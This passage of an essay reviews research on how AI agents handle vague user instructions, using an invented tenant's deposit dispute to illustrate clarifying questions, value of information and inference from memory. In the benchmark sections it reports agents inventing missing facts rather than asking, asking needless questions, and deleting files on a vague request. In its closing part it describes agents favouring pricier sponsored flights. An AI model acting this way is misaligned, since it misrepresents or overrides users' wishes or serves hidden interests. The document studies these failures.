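Finally, people sometimes hold things back on purpose. One of Bean's participants appears to have kept some symptoms secret to test whether the model's suggestions fitted them. That is a clever way to check a chatbot, but it's risky with an agent, which may act before the test is over. The invented tenant might withhold details for other reasons, such as embarrassment about a wine stain or fear that the agent will reveal the $900 figure.

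Users may leave out a detail because they think it is unimportant or because they distrust the agent, and these causes need different remedies. A good interviewer can ask about an inspection report that a tenant thought didn't matter. Asking more questions probably won't get a secret out of someone who distrusts the agent, and might make the distrust worse.

### How experienced users brief an AI

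People who use AI heavily behave quite differently from Bean's participants. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to think of a project lasting several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each.

The briefs averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. People gave the colleague a goal and some reasons to care about it, but gave the AI detailed instructions meant to keep it from deviating. All 16 specified what the AI should produce, and half listed the sources it should use. Many also told it when to stop and check in.

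One participant who was planning a home renovation told the AI to consult the city's building and planning departments. He would not have told a human to do this, because he would expect anyone worth hiring to know it already.

Participants thought that an AI would follow an instruction literally and miss its point, and they expected it to "steamroll right ahead" when it should have stopped to ask. Several of the additions match parts of a specification that the invented tenant left blank, such as evidence and when to stop or ask. Knowing to add them is a skill that varies between people.

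It's less clear that the long briefs were any better. No agent carried them out, and the participants were imagining models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer ones have overtaken. The length itself may be a problem, since Yang and colleagues found that models can follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt gets longer. The participants didn't much like writing this way either. One felt that handing over a list of instructions had an intimidating "finality", and many wanted an AI that would ask them questions before it started.

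One participant pointed out that people often lack a clear picture of what they want when a project begins. Even someone skilled at writing briefs can't write down a decision they haven't made. Petridis and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI should produce a rough draft early on, so that users can react to it.

### Wishes that form when someone asks

The symptoms in Bean's scenarios existed whether or not anyone mentioned them, but the same may not be true of preferences. Decision psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and that how they are asked affects the answer.

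Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave the classic demonstration in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They showed people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two are worth almost the same on average:

0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

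Participants chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

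A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. If so, neither answer is obviously the real preference. Slovic argued more generally in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build their preferences as they answer.

A personal agent can therefore help create a user's intention by the way it asks about it. Suppose the agent asks the tenant, "What is the least you would accept?" The tenant thinks about dollars and says $1,100. If the agent had asked, "Would you rather have $900 next week or $1,200 in three months?", the tenant might have thought about the rent due on Friday and taken the $900. An agent that asked only one of these questions would record the answer as the tenant's wish, and the tenant would probably agree. This makes it hard to say which answer a faithful agent should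 act on.

This argument has limits. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched their bets to be about equally attractive, so it isn't surprising that the wording affected which one people preferred. Different wording would change hardly anyone's preference for winning $4 over losing it. People also have settled tastes in familiar things, like how they take their coffee, and can report those without having to construct a preference.

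In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that people can have a lasting disposition to like something they haven't yet encountered, and that this disposition shows only once they try it. On that view, a tenant who winces at the tone of a draft letter has discovered a preference they already had.

People also refuse to trade some things at all. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these "protected values" in their 1997 paper, *Protected Values*, and their examples include people who reject the destruction of a natural forest whatever the benefit. Such refusals can soften when someone presents a hard enough case, but they're much firmer than a price a person has just thought of.

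I think the most plausible reading is that both kinds of wish turn up in the same errand.

The hypothetical tenant probably needed a reference before the agent asked anything, and would still want one under almost any wording of the question. The tenant may have thought of the $900 figure only when somebody mentioned a quick settlement. An agent can reasonably treat the reference as a fixed requirement, but it should check the $900 with the tenant again when the landlord makes a real offer.

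## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

An agent saves the tenant little work if it checks every detail with them, but it may send the wrong letter if it checks nothing. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) recommend in *ADEPTS*, a set of design principles from Meta, that an agent clarify the user's goal, context and constraints "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". That condition covers almost any uncertainty, even one that affects only the letter's sign-off. Decision theory gives a stricter rule, which is to ask only when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the time and annoyance of asking.

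### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer wrote about it in 1961, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents.

The agent starts with a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the person might want. *U*(θ, *a*) is how good action *a* would be for someone who wanted θ. If the agent acts without asking, the best it can expect is

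V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

Now suppose it asks question *q* and gets answer *y*. Its belief changes to *b_y*, and it chooses the best action again. The value of the question is the average result over all possible answers, minus what the agent could have expected anyway:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

*p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*. If *c* is the cost of asking, the agent picks the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c* and asks it only if that difference is positive.

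In the invented tenant example, suppose the agent can send either a firm demand or a conciliatory offer, but doesn't know whether the tenant cares more about the money or the reference. These values are also invented and include what a good reference is worth to the tenant.

| Letter | Money matters most (probability 0.6) | Reference matters most (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
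| Firm demand | $1,100 | $200 | $740 |
| Conciliatory offer | $800 | $900 | $840 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should send the conciliatory offer, which is worth 0.6 × $800 + 0.4 × $900 = $840. Although the agent thinks the money probably matters more, a firm demand would do too much damage if that guess is wrong.

If the agent asks and gets a reliable answer, it can send the right letter each time. The average value is then 0.6 × $1,100 + 0.4 × $900 = $1,020, so the question is worth $180. Few people would pay $180 to avoid reading one message, so the agent should ask.

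When an agent is unsure what a user wants, a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. If the conciliatory offer were worth $1,150 to a tenant who cared most about money, it would be the better letter in both cases. Asking wouldn't help then, even though the agent would be just as unsure what the tenant wanted.

### When the person isn't sure either

The $180 figure depends on the tenant's answer always being right. A non-expert may not know how much a reference matters until a letting agency asks for one.

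Suppose the answer is right 80% of the time, whichever thing matters most. The agent still does best by following it, and can now expect

0.6 × (0.8 × $1,100 + 0.2 × $800) + 0.4 × (0.8 × $900 + 0.2 × $200) = $928.

The question is now worth $88, less than half as much as before. If the answer is right with probability *r*, following it is worth $560 + $460*r*, which equals the $840 expected without asking when *r* is about 0.61. Below that, the agent would do better to send the conciliatory offer whatever the tenant said. If the tenant answered at random and the agent followed the answer, the expected value would be $790, $50 less than without asking.

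An agent can therefore gain a lot by making a question easier to answer well. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $46 in this example. "Do you prioritise the relationship?" probably gets a worse answer than "A firm letter could annoy her. Will you need a reference from her for your next flat?"

Letting people say that they don't know also helps. Suppose the tenant knows the answer 60% of the time. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", and the tenant picks one at random when unsure, they will be right 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the question is worth $88. If they can say "not sure" instead of guessing, the agent can trust the other answers and send the conciliatory offer when the tenant is unsure. The question is then worth $108 (0.6 × $180).

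This arithmetic assumes the tenant has a settled preference, which they can report correctly or incorrectly. If they form the preference while answering, it isn't clear what being right 80% of the time would mean.

### Letting a model do the calculation

A real agent has no table of values to consult, so Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability of each thing the person might want, predict how the person would answer each question, and then revise its estimates as if it had received each answer.

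Tests of this method covered guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In one test, the agent had to identify either an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, or a patient's disease from a list of 15, for 10 points. With the same penalty per question, it asked more questions before diagnosing a disease than before naming an animal, as the rule recommends when more is at stake. An agent that asks until it reaches a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, doesn't take the stakes into account. Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

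The method did badly when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method had kept asking questions when it should have stopped. Its rule is also limited by the accuracy of the model's probabilities, which was lower for diseases than for animals.

Dong and colleagues also chose the points and the penalty for each question themselves. The tenant's agent would have to guess how many dollars a reference is worth and how annoying a question is. The tenth question of the day is surely more annoying than the first, but the method applied the same penalty to both.

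A harder problem is that the agent has to list in advance what the user might want. If "needs a reference" isn't on the list, the formula gives no value to finding out about it. Dong and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. An agent can therefore use the rule to decide whether to ask about something it has already thought of, but the rule is poor at valuing a question such as "Is there anything else I should know?"

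### Four ways to ask

An agent could find out about the reference in several ways.

| Form | What an agent might ask the invented tenant |
|---|---|
| Open interview | "What could go wrong here that would bother you, even if you got the money?" |
| Closed question | "Will you need a reference from this landlord? Yes, no or not sure" |
| Choice between worked examples | "Letter A demands $1,200 within 14 days. Letter B offers to settle for $900 this week. Which would you rather send?" |
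| Draft for correction | "Here is the letter I plan to send. What would you change?" |

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of ways to elicit people's preferences. In its approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes using open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote their own prompt or, for one topic, labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how well GPT-4 could predict those judgments from what each person had told it.

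Each of the 388 participants gave their views on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Yes-or-no questions worked better than self-written prompts on all three topics, although the study was too small to be confident in the result about stealing bread. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

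For email addresses, predictions based on prompts people wrote themselves were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. The difference may have been noise, but some people had written rules that didn't match their own judgments. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Similarly, a tenant might write "be as tough as you like" and then object to the first tough letter. Showing people examples is a good way to catch such mistakes, because people often judge a case better than they can state a rule.

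GATE relied on GPT-4 to choose good questions, without explicitly estimating how useful each answer would be. Several successors add such an estimate. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses probabilities to choose questions for a new user the system knows nothing about. It compares this method with a model prompted with sensible instructions to ask one question at a time, offer levels such as "brief/moderate/detailed", and leave out of the user's profile anything they have no strong preference about. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead trains agents to ask, rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later actions more reliable.

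Drafts have had less testing, but *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of something close to them. The Google researchers built a health chatbot that asked for context in the main column and showed its best answer so far in a panel alongside. In a blinded comparison, 130 people used both this chatbot and an ordinary one for their own health questions, and they rated the one that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to them. The layout may explain some of the difference, and the ratings don't show whether the advice was correct. Still, the design would suit the tenant well, because they could watch the letter change as they answered and stop once it looked right.

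The four forms work best at different moments. Only an open question is likely to bring up a wish that the agent hasn't considered, so it makes sense to ask one early. Closed questions are quick and suit a choice the agent has already identified. Examples and drafts are better for things like tone, which people recognise more easily than they describe. A draft is a poor way to discover that a tenant wants a reference, though, because a tenant who is busy correcting the dates may not notice that the letter could put that reference at risk.

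### How often agents ask

Agents often act on a guess when they should ask. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests ten language models in 6,120 conversations with simulated users, some of whom answer unclearly, and finds that the models consistently ask too few clarifying questions.

*AM-Bench*, which removes or blurs parts of a task, also records how often agents ask for clarification. It ran the same five models in four harnesses, the software around a model. In three of them, agents asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with damaged instructions, while in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. The harness can therefore make a large difference to how often an agent asks. A tenant choosing between two apps built on the same model would have no easy way to know which was more likely to ask.

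The agents in *AM-Bench* never got replies to their requests for clarification, so the paper estimates what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked for clarification, the paper replaces its result with that agent's average result on the same task with full information. This generously assumes that one request would bring back everything that was missing.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Success observed | Estimated success with answers |
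|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Asking would therefore help agents complete a fair amount of unfinished work but prevent few broken rules. The gain of 3.2 points suggests that agents asked in only about one run in twenty when constraints were missing. The tenant can probably rely on an agent to ask which landlord they mean, but not to ask whether it may threaten the landlord.

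LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues, contains 285 incomplete versions of office, coding and tool-use tasks. Agents had a tool for contacting a simulated user, who knew the missing facts and answered only questions about them. On the 100 tool-use tasks, agents asked in 50% to 97% of runs, far more often than in *AM-Bench*, perhaps because they had this tool.

Getting answers to their questions helped the models considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions on its own and 78% when it could ask someone. On the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. All these models now have successors, whose rates probably differ.

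### How well they ask

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that asking is a skill separate from doing the task. It has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps for things like shopping, email and music. Some tasks have ambiguous instructions, some are impossible, and some need the user's approval. 210 tasks combine two or three of these problems.

The simulated user knows a short list of facts and gives each one only if the agent asks about it. If the agent asks about anything else, the user replies with something like "Please decide it yourself." The researchers read 312 of these replies and found four that were wrong.

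The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the errands. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. When the researchers gave it all the user's answers at the start, it completed 78.1%, and when the user refused to tell it anything, it completed 12.8%. So most of the difficulty lay in getting the information from the user.

When agents failed an errand, they had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. More than half of the questions they did ask were not on the list of necessary ones, though some may still have been reasonable. Agents that asked more questions did not reliably score higher, and some scored lower.

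Chen and colleagues describe several ways asking goes wrong. An agent may notice a gap and invent the missing fact. It may ask a question too vague for the user to tell what the problem is. Even a good answer can do harm if the agent then forgets part of the original request. In the invented case, the agent might learn that the reference matters and write a good letter that leaves out the $1,200.

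Some of these questions could not have come up at the start. In one errand, the user's brother has sent money for shopping, and the agent has to notice that the amount doesn't match the items on his list. The user then checks with the brother, who had forgotten to mention a paper shredder. An interview before the task would have missed this, because neither the user nor the agent knew about the mismatch. The tenant's agent might find an old email in which the landlord agreed to keep $150 for a broken blind. It should read through the emails before deciding what to ask, and ask before sending a letter that demands the full amount.

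### Asking too much

A benchmark of only incomplete tasks rewards an agent for asking every time. To avoid this, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves half of its shopping and household tasks complete, so an agent loses credit for asking a needless question as well as for failing to ask a necessary one.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, measured how many needless questions agents ask. Their ClarifyBench contains several hundred requests about documents, cars, shares, travel and computer files, some clear, some ambiguous and some impossible. A basic agent using GPT-4o was poor at recognizing when it had enough information. It asked an average of 2.15 questions about the clear requests, which needed none, and 2.68 about the ambiguous ones.

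The SAGE-Agent system treats each tool as a form with blanks to fill in, such as the city and date for a flight-booking tool. It estimates how much each question would narrow down the possible ways to fill in the form, and subtracts a penalty if it has already asked about the same blank. On ambiguous requests, it asked an average of 1.39 questions, compared with 2.56 for the most accurate competing system, and got slightly more of the actions exactly right (59.7% compared with 55.7%). It still asked an average of 1.08 questions when requests were already clear.

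Adding the penalty for repetition cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and barely changed accuracy, so most of the questions it removed had been useless.

An email tool, like a debt recovery form, has no field for the landlord's goodwill. SAGE-Agent also treats every wrong action as equally bad, whereas the value-of-information rule lets an agent ask more questions when a mistake would do more harm. A tenant would want few questions about formatting and at least one about the reference.

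How much an agent expects a question to burden the user also affects how much it asks. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times with each.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain in average progress on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
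| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The very busy user got fewer than half as many questions as the user who was waiting, but kept about two thirds of the benefit. The agent dropped its less useful questions first, though some of those it dropped had been worth asking. Users can give a short instruction, such as "Only interrupt me if it would change what you send", and an agent can probably follow it. This instruction would be riskier in the tenant's case than in this test, because a letter with no factual errors can still lose the tenant the reference.

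Asking more questions can add little benefit. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 asked more often and gained less than half as much per question.

These studies use simulated users, so they can measure how many questions an agent asks but not how much the questions annoy people. Sayres and colleagues interviewed people who were using a chatbot for real health worries, and found that the users valued being asked for context even when this delayed the answer by several turns. One version of the chatbot asked between four and ten questions before it answered. People may be less patient with questions about groceries than about a worrying symptom, and their patience with questions about a $1,200 deposit is probably somewhere in between.

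### Questions people can't answer

A relevant question can still waste the user's time if they don't know the answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its tests by grading each question on the effort it demands. A low-effort question asks for something the user already has in mind. A medium-effort one makes them think and then reply "I don't know", and a high-effort one requires them to do research. Giving a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything also counts as high effort, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

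By this standard, GPT-5 kept the user's effort low in only 36.6% of coding sessions and 43.2% of web research sessions. Training that penalised demanding questions raised a smaller model's score on coding sessions from 43.7% to 75.6%. When the researchers rewarded that model only for getting the task right, it improved at coding but not at asking questions, and scored 42.5%.

The hypothetical tenant doesn't know the law on deposits, so the agent should look it up and ask only for the fact it needs, with a question such as "Did you get a letter saying which bank was holding your deposit?" In general, it makes sense for the agent to research the law and ask the tenant about what they want and remember.

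Combining several questions also makes them harder to answer. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common was asking about more than one thing at once. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople found such questions hard to answer concisely. The answers can be harder to interpret too. If a user replies "yes" to "Do you need a reference, and would you take less if she paid quickly?", they could mean either or both. Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes matched answers to the wrong questions when they asked several together.

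### Questions that steer the answer

People may accept what a question suggests. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the final judgments of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written their own prompts, and found no shift. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared groups, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They also asked about stealing bread, and most people have firmer views on that than on what a quick settlement is worth, so questions about a settlement may influence them more.

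Examples may steer people more strongly. Sayres and colleagues mention that users of an app for identifying skin problems tended to anchor on the pictures it showed them. The choice between Letter A and Letter B has the same weakness. It suggests to the tenant that $900 is a normal sum to settle for, when they might have held out for $1,050. It also leaves out a polite letter that asks for the full $1,200, which might have suited them better than either.

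When an agent negotiates with a landlord for a tenant, it can avoid suggesting a figure by asking for the tenant's own first. People can give different answers when they name a price and when they choose between offers, so the agent could ask both ways when a lot depends on the result, though this adds a question. If the tenant says they won't go below $1,100 and then picks a letter with a $900 offer, they haven't settled on a figure, and the agent shouldn't offer the landlord either one yet.

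## Filling gaps from memory, habits and defaults

An agent that doesn't ask for clarification still has to decide what the person meant. It can guess better if it combines the instruction with what it already knows about the person. Bayes' theorem describes how to combine the two.

### How the guess works

The prior, P(θ), is the agent's starting belief about what the person wants (θ). When the agent sees a piece of evidence *e*, such as the person's words or something they did last year, it updates the prior:

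P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) P(θ) / P(e).

P(*e* | θ) is how likely the evidence would be if the person wanted θ. P(*e*) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the invented tenant's agent has to work out whether the tenant would settle for less money soon or hold out for the full $1,200, and that 30% of tenants would settle. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

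| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the tenant would settle | Chance if the tenant would hold out | Probability that the tenant would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| The tenant writes "get my deposit back" | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| The tenant accepted a partial refund from an airline last year | 60% | 20% | 49% |
| An email shows that rent is due on Friday and the tenant's account is nearly empty | 50% | 25% | 66% |

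The instruction barely helps to distinguish the two kinds of tenant, because both might well write it. Most of the evidence comes from the refund and the email, neither of which the tenant mentioned.

The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent once the tenant's wish is known. If the tenant took the airline's offer because money was short then too, the refund and the bank balance partly reflect the same fact. The agent would then count that fact twice, and 66% would be too high.

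A language model produces a plan from the instruction and any notes about the user, usually without calculating this sum. But the formula helps show where a guess can go wrong.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to their users, describes records from before a task as a prior, or starting estimate, about the user. What happens during the task then shows what the user wants at that moment. The survey notes that stated preferences are informative but scarce, so systems often rely on preferences inferred from behaviour.

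Xu and colleagues also distinguish how someone likes to communicate, which is often stable across tasks, from what they care about in a particular situation, which varies more. An agent that has read a hundred of the tenant's emails could therefore probably copy their tone, but the emails would be much weaker evidence of what settlement the tenant would accept.

### Where the prior comes from

Stored memory can be out of date. The tenant may have had a different job when they accepted the airline's refund. Suppose there is an even chance that accepting the refund is no longer evidence of what they want, in which case 40% of either group would have accepted it. The final probability that the tenant would settle then falls from 66% to 52%, which is close to even odds. An agent that keeps the note "accepts partial refunds" without a date or a reason cannot make this correction.

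Past behaviour can reflect habit or convenience more than preference. If the airline's form offered only a refund, the refund would be no evidence of a preference, and the probability would be 39%, which reverses the agent's best guess. People also pay small fees they resent because complaining takes too long. An agent that learned from those payments might conclude that the tenant doesn't mind losing money, when the tenant may have wanted an agent precisely so that somebody would complain.

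If the agent knows little about the person, it can guess their preferences from those of people who seem similar, but this risks stereotyping. A student might be more likely than average to need the money quickly, but this one may have savings and a strong dislike of being cheated. Money.ca, a Canadian personal finance site, advises shoppers to limit what an agent knows about their socio-economic status. This prevents some wrong guesses but also withholds information that might have made the agent more useful.

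Models also have habits in how they interpret instructions. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks with budgets and coupons. 85% of outputs stayed within the budget when the request set a maximum price, and 87% did when it gave an explicit range, but only 49% landed in the intended range when the request was to spend "around" a certain amount. The agents often spent too little, apparently because they took "around" to mean "no more than". Someone who asked for a wedding present costing around $100 might get a $40 one, and the agent would have no sign that anything was wrong.

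Finally, the provider chooses defaults for when the agent has no better information. These tend to suit average tastes. If 70% of tenants want the full amount, an agent that always demands it will be right for most tenants but wrong for every tenant who would rather settle. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that its defaults won't work for all users. It also gives an example of a bad guess: a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

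### When looking costs something

An agent can often improve its guess by looking things up, but a vague goal leaves it to decide how much to look up. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this with eight language models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. The models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*). The researchers varied whether the goal clearly asked for the lowest price per weight and whether each request had a simulated cost of $10.

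| Goal | Chose the lowest unit price when looking was free | Chose it when each look cost $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The vague goal did little harm when information was free, presumably because the models defaulted to looking for good value, which most people would assume a coffee buyer wants. Adding a cost lowered the success rate by 60 points with the vague goal but only 11 with the specific one. Models with the vague goal often skipped the package weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. They also skipped the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. Because that separation was artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, though the models could still skip the weight.

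The models may not have been wrong to skip it. *Paying to Know* (2026), which discusses markets where agents buy product information, proposes that an agent should stop buying facts once the next one is worth less than its price. For example, few people would pay $10 to check the weight of a bag of coffee. By that standard, an agent with a vague goal may have behaved more sensibly than one that paid to find the cheapest bag.

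The result matters more for what it suggests about effort. Real agents also have limited time and computing power, and a user who gives a vague goal can't see which checks the agent skipped. In the tenant's case, three years of email might include the landlord's written agreement to return the full deposit, but an agent told to "get my deposit back" might read only the last month.

### When a description turns into a budget

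More background helps an agent guess, but its behavior can then reveal the guess. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for wireless headphones on behalf of a made-up consumer. The model talked with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another model then read the conversation, without seeing the product catalogue, and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

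The researchers used six target amounts, from $50 to $500, and two kinds of instruction. In one, the buyer's agent received no budget, only a description of the consumer, such as a mid-career consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. In the other, the agent received the budget as a number and was told to keep it secret. They ran each combination 60 times, for a total of 720 conversations.

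When the agent had a description, the estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the target and missed the target by an average of $48. When it had a secret number, they rose by only $0.21 per dollar and missed by an average of $92. The agent could therefore hide a number it was given fairly well, but it revealed the budget when it had only a description.

Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence". An agent shopping for a consultant asks about noise cancellation on long flights, while one shopping for a student raises concerns about a $40 price difference. Deleting the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations afterwards hardly helped, since the estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar. Removing all financial language from the original descriptions lowered this to $0.85.

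But these consumers had no real budgets. The researchers decided what a consultant or a student would pay and wrote descriptions to match. The close fit shows that the buyer's agent and the model reading the conversation make the same assumptions as the researchers about what such people spend. Those assumptions would be wrong for a real consultant who hates spending money on headphones, so the agent might look for pairs that are too expensive and the seller might quote too high a price.

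The experiment shows that when an agent fills a gap from a description, its guess may be a stereotype, and other people can read it. Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions to the agent can't prevent this leak, because the agent is doing what the consumer asked. They suggest changing the system instead, for example by adding an intermediary that hides who the buyer is or a set of profiles that the agent rotates. Either change would make the agent's shopping less tailored to the consumer.

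Their evidence against instructions is weaker than their evidence for the leak, because deleting words from a finished conversation is different from telling an agent from the start to ask the questions any customer might ask. The secret-budget results suggest that a simpler precaution for some purchases is to give the agent a budget and the features that matter, without personal background.

### What developers tell their models

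OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should interpret people, and both warn that the models don't always behave as the documents describe.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec with five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as saying that faithfulness to human intent is "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

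The Spec also limits this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage according to which a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model may predict that a user will regret sending an angry email, and it can tell them so. But it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on memory and other context, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the update. Under this section, models should weigh the benefit of using a memory against the risk that it is stale, misread or unsuitable for the audience. They should treat a one-off request as a one-off unless the user says otherwise, and keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred. When something is unclear, sensitive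 or expensive, they should state their assumption or ask. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

Anthropic's document is more about judgment. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to find the most plausible reading of what someone wants, "neither too literally nor too liberally". They list five things to consider, which would apply to the invented tenant roughly like this:

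- The immediate desire is to get the $1,200.
- The final goal may be to pay the rent on a new flat.
- The background desiderata are standards the tenant might not mention even if asked, such as not insulting the landlord.
- Autonomy means that the tenant may accept a poor offer if they want to.
- Wellbeing includes the stress of not knowing whether they can pay the rent.

The two documents agree on much. Suppose the tenant is furious and orders the agent to threaten a lawsuit tonight. Under either document, the agent should mention the reference and then respect the tenant's decision. Claude might also bring up the stress, because Askell and Carlsmith ask it to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing.

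The two documents differ more over old instructions. Suppose the tenant told the agent last spring to be "ruthless" with a phone company. Under OpenAI's rules, that request applied only to the phone company, so the agent shouldn't carry it over to a landlord. Askell and Carlsmith's account of helpfulness contains no such rule, so Claude would have to judge whether the tenant wants the same tone again. Both agents would probably write politely, but the tenant could predict this more easily from OpenAI's document. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable, but they generally prefer judgment because rules often fail to anticipate a situation.

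The documents might also lead agents to check with users to different degrees. An agent following OpenAI's rules might tell the tenant, "I'm assuming you want the full $1,200," before writing to the landlord, since the letter is arguably a sensitive matter. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity, but they also consider it a fault to check in needlessly on simple agent tasks. Claude might reasonably send a polite request for the full amount and check with the tenant only if the landlord offered less.

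Neither document settles the hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers. The one about bank details does, because a sudden change of account is a well-known sign of fraud, while the tenant's seven words contain no such warning.

### Whose interests fill the gap

Whoever chooses the prior can influence what the agent does without changing the instruction. Suppose the provider earns a fee whenever a user files a court claim, and lowers the share of tenants the agent assumes would settle from 30% to 10%. With the same evidence, the agent's final probability that this tenant would settle falls from 66% to 33%. The agent then treats the tenant as someone who wants to fight, and the tenant cannot see why.

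A party that influences an agent in this way is sometimes called a shadow principal, because the agent partly serves someone the user never chose. The shadow principal could be the provider, an advertiser or a shop that pays commission.

There is some evidence that models favour sponsors. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study by Princeton and the University of Washington that tested 23 language models on booking flights. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. A vague request makes such a choice easier to excuse, because if a traveller asked for something "convenient", an agent could justify almost any flight by its departure time.

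Some of these other interests are open. Askell and Carlsmith call both users and the businesses that build products on Claude "principals", and they ask Claude to respect a business's reasonable product decisions without demanding a reason. OpenAI lets developers direct an application within its rules, and users direct the work within the developer's limits. KIberblick notes that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction from the same level or a higher one. If the tenant used an agent on a property website whose main customers were landlords, the site could tell the agent to propose mediation first, and the tenant's old remark that they hate mediation wouldn't override that instruction.

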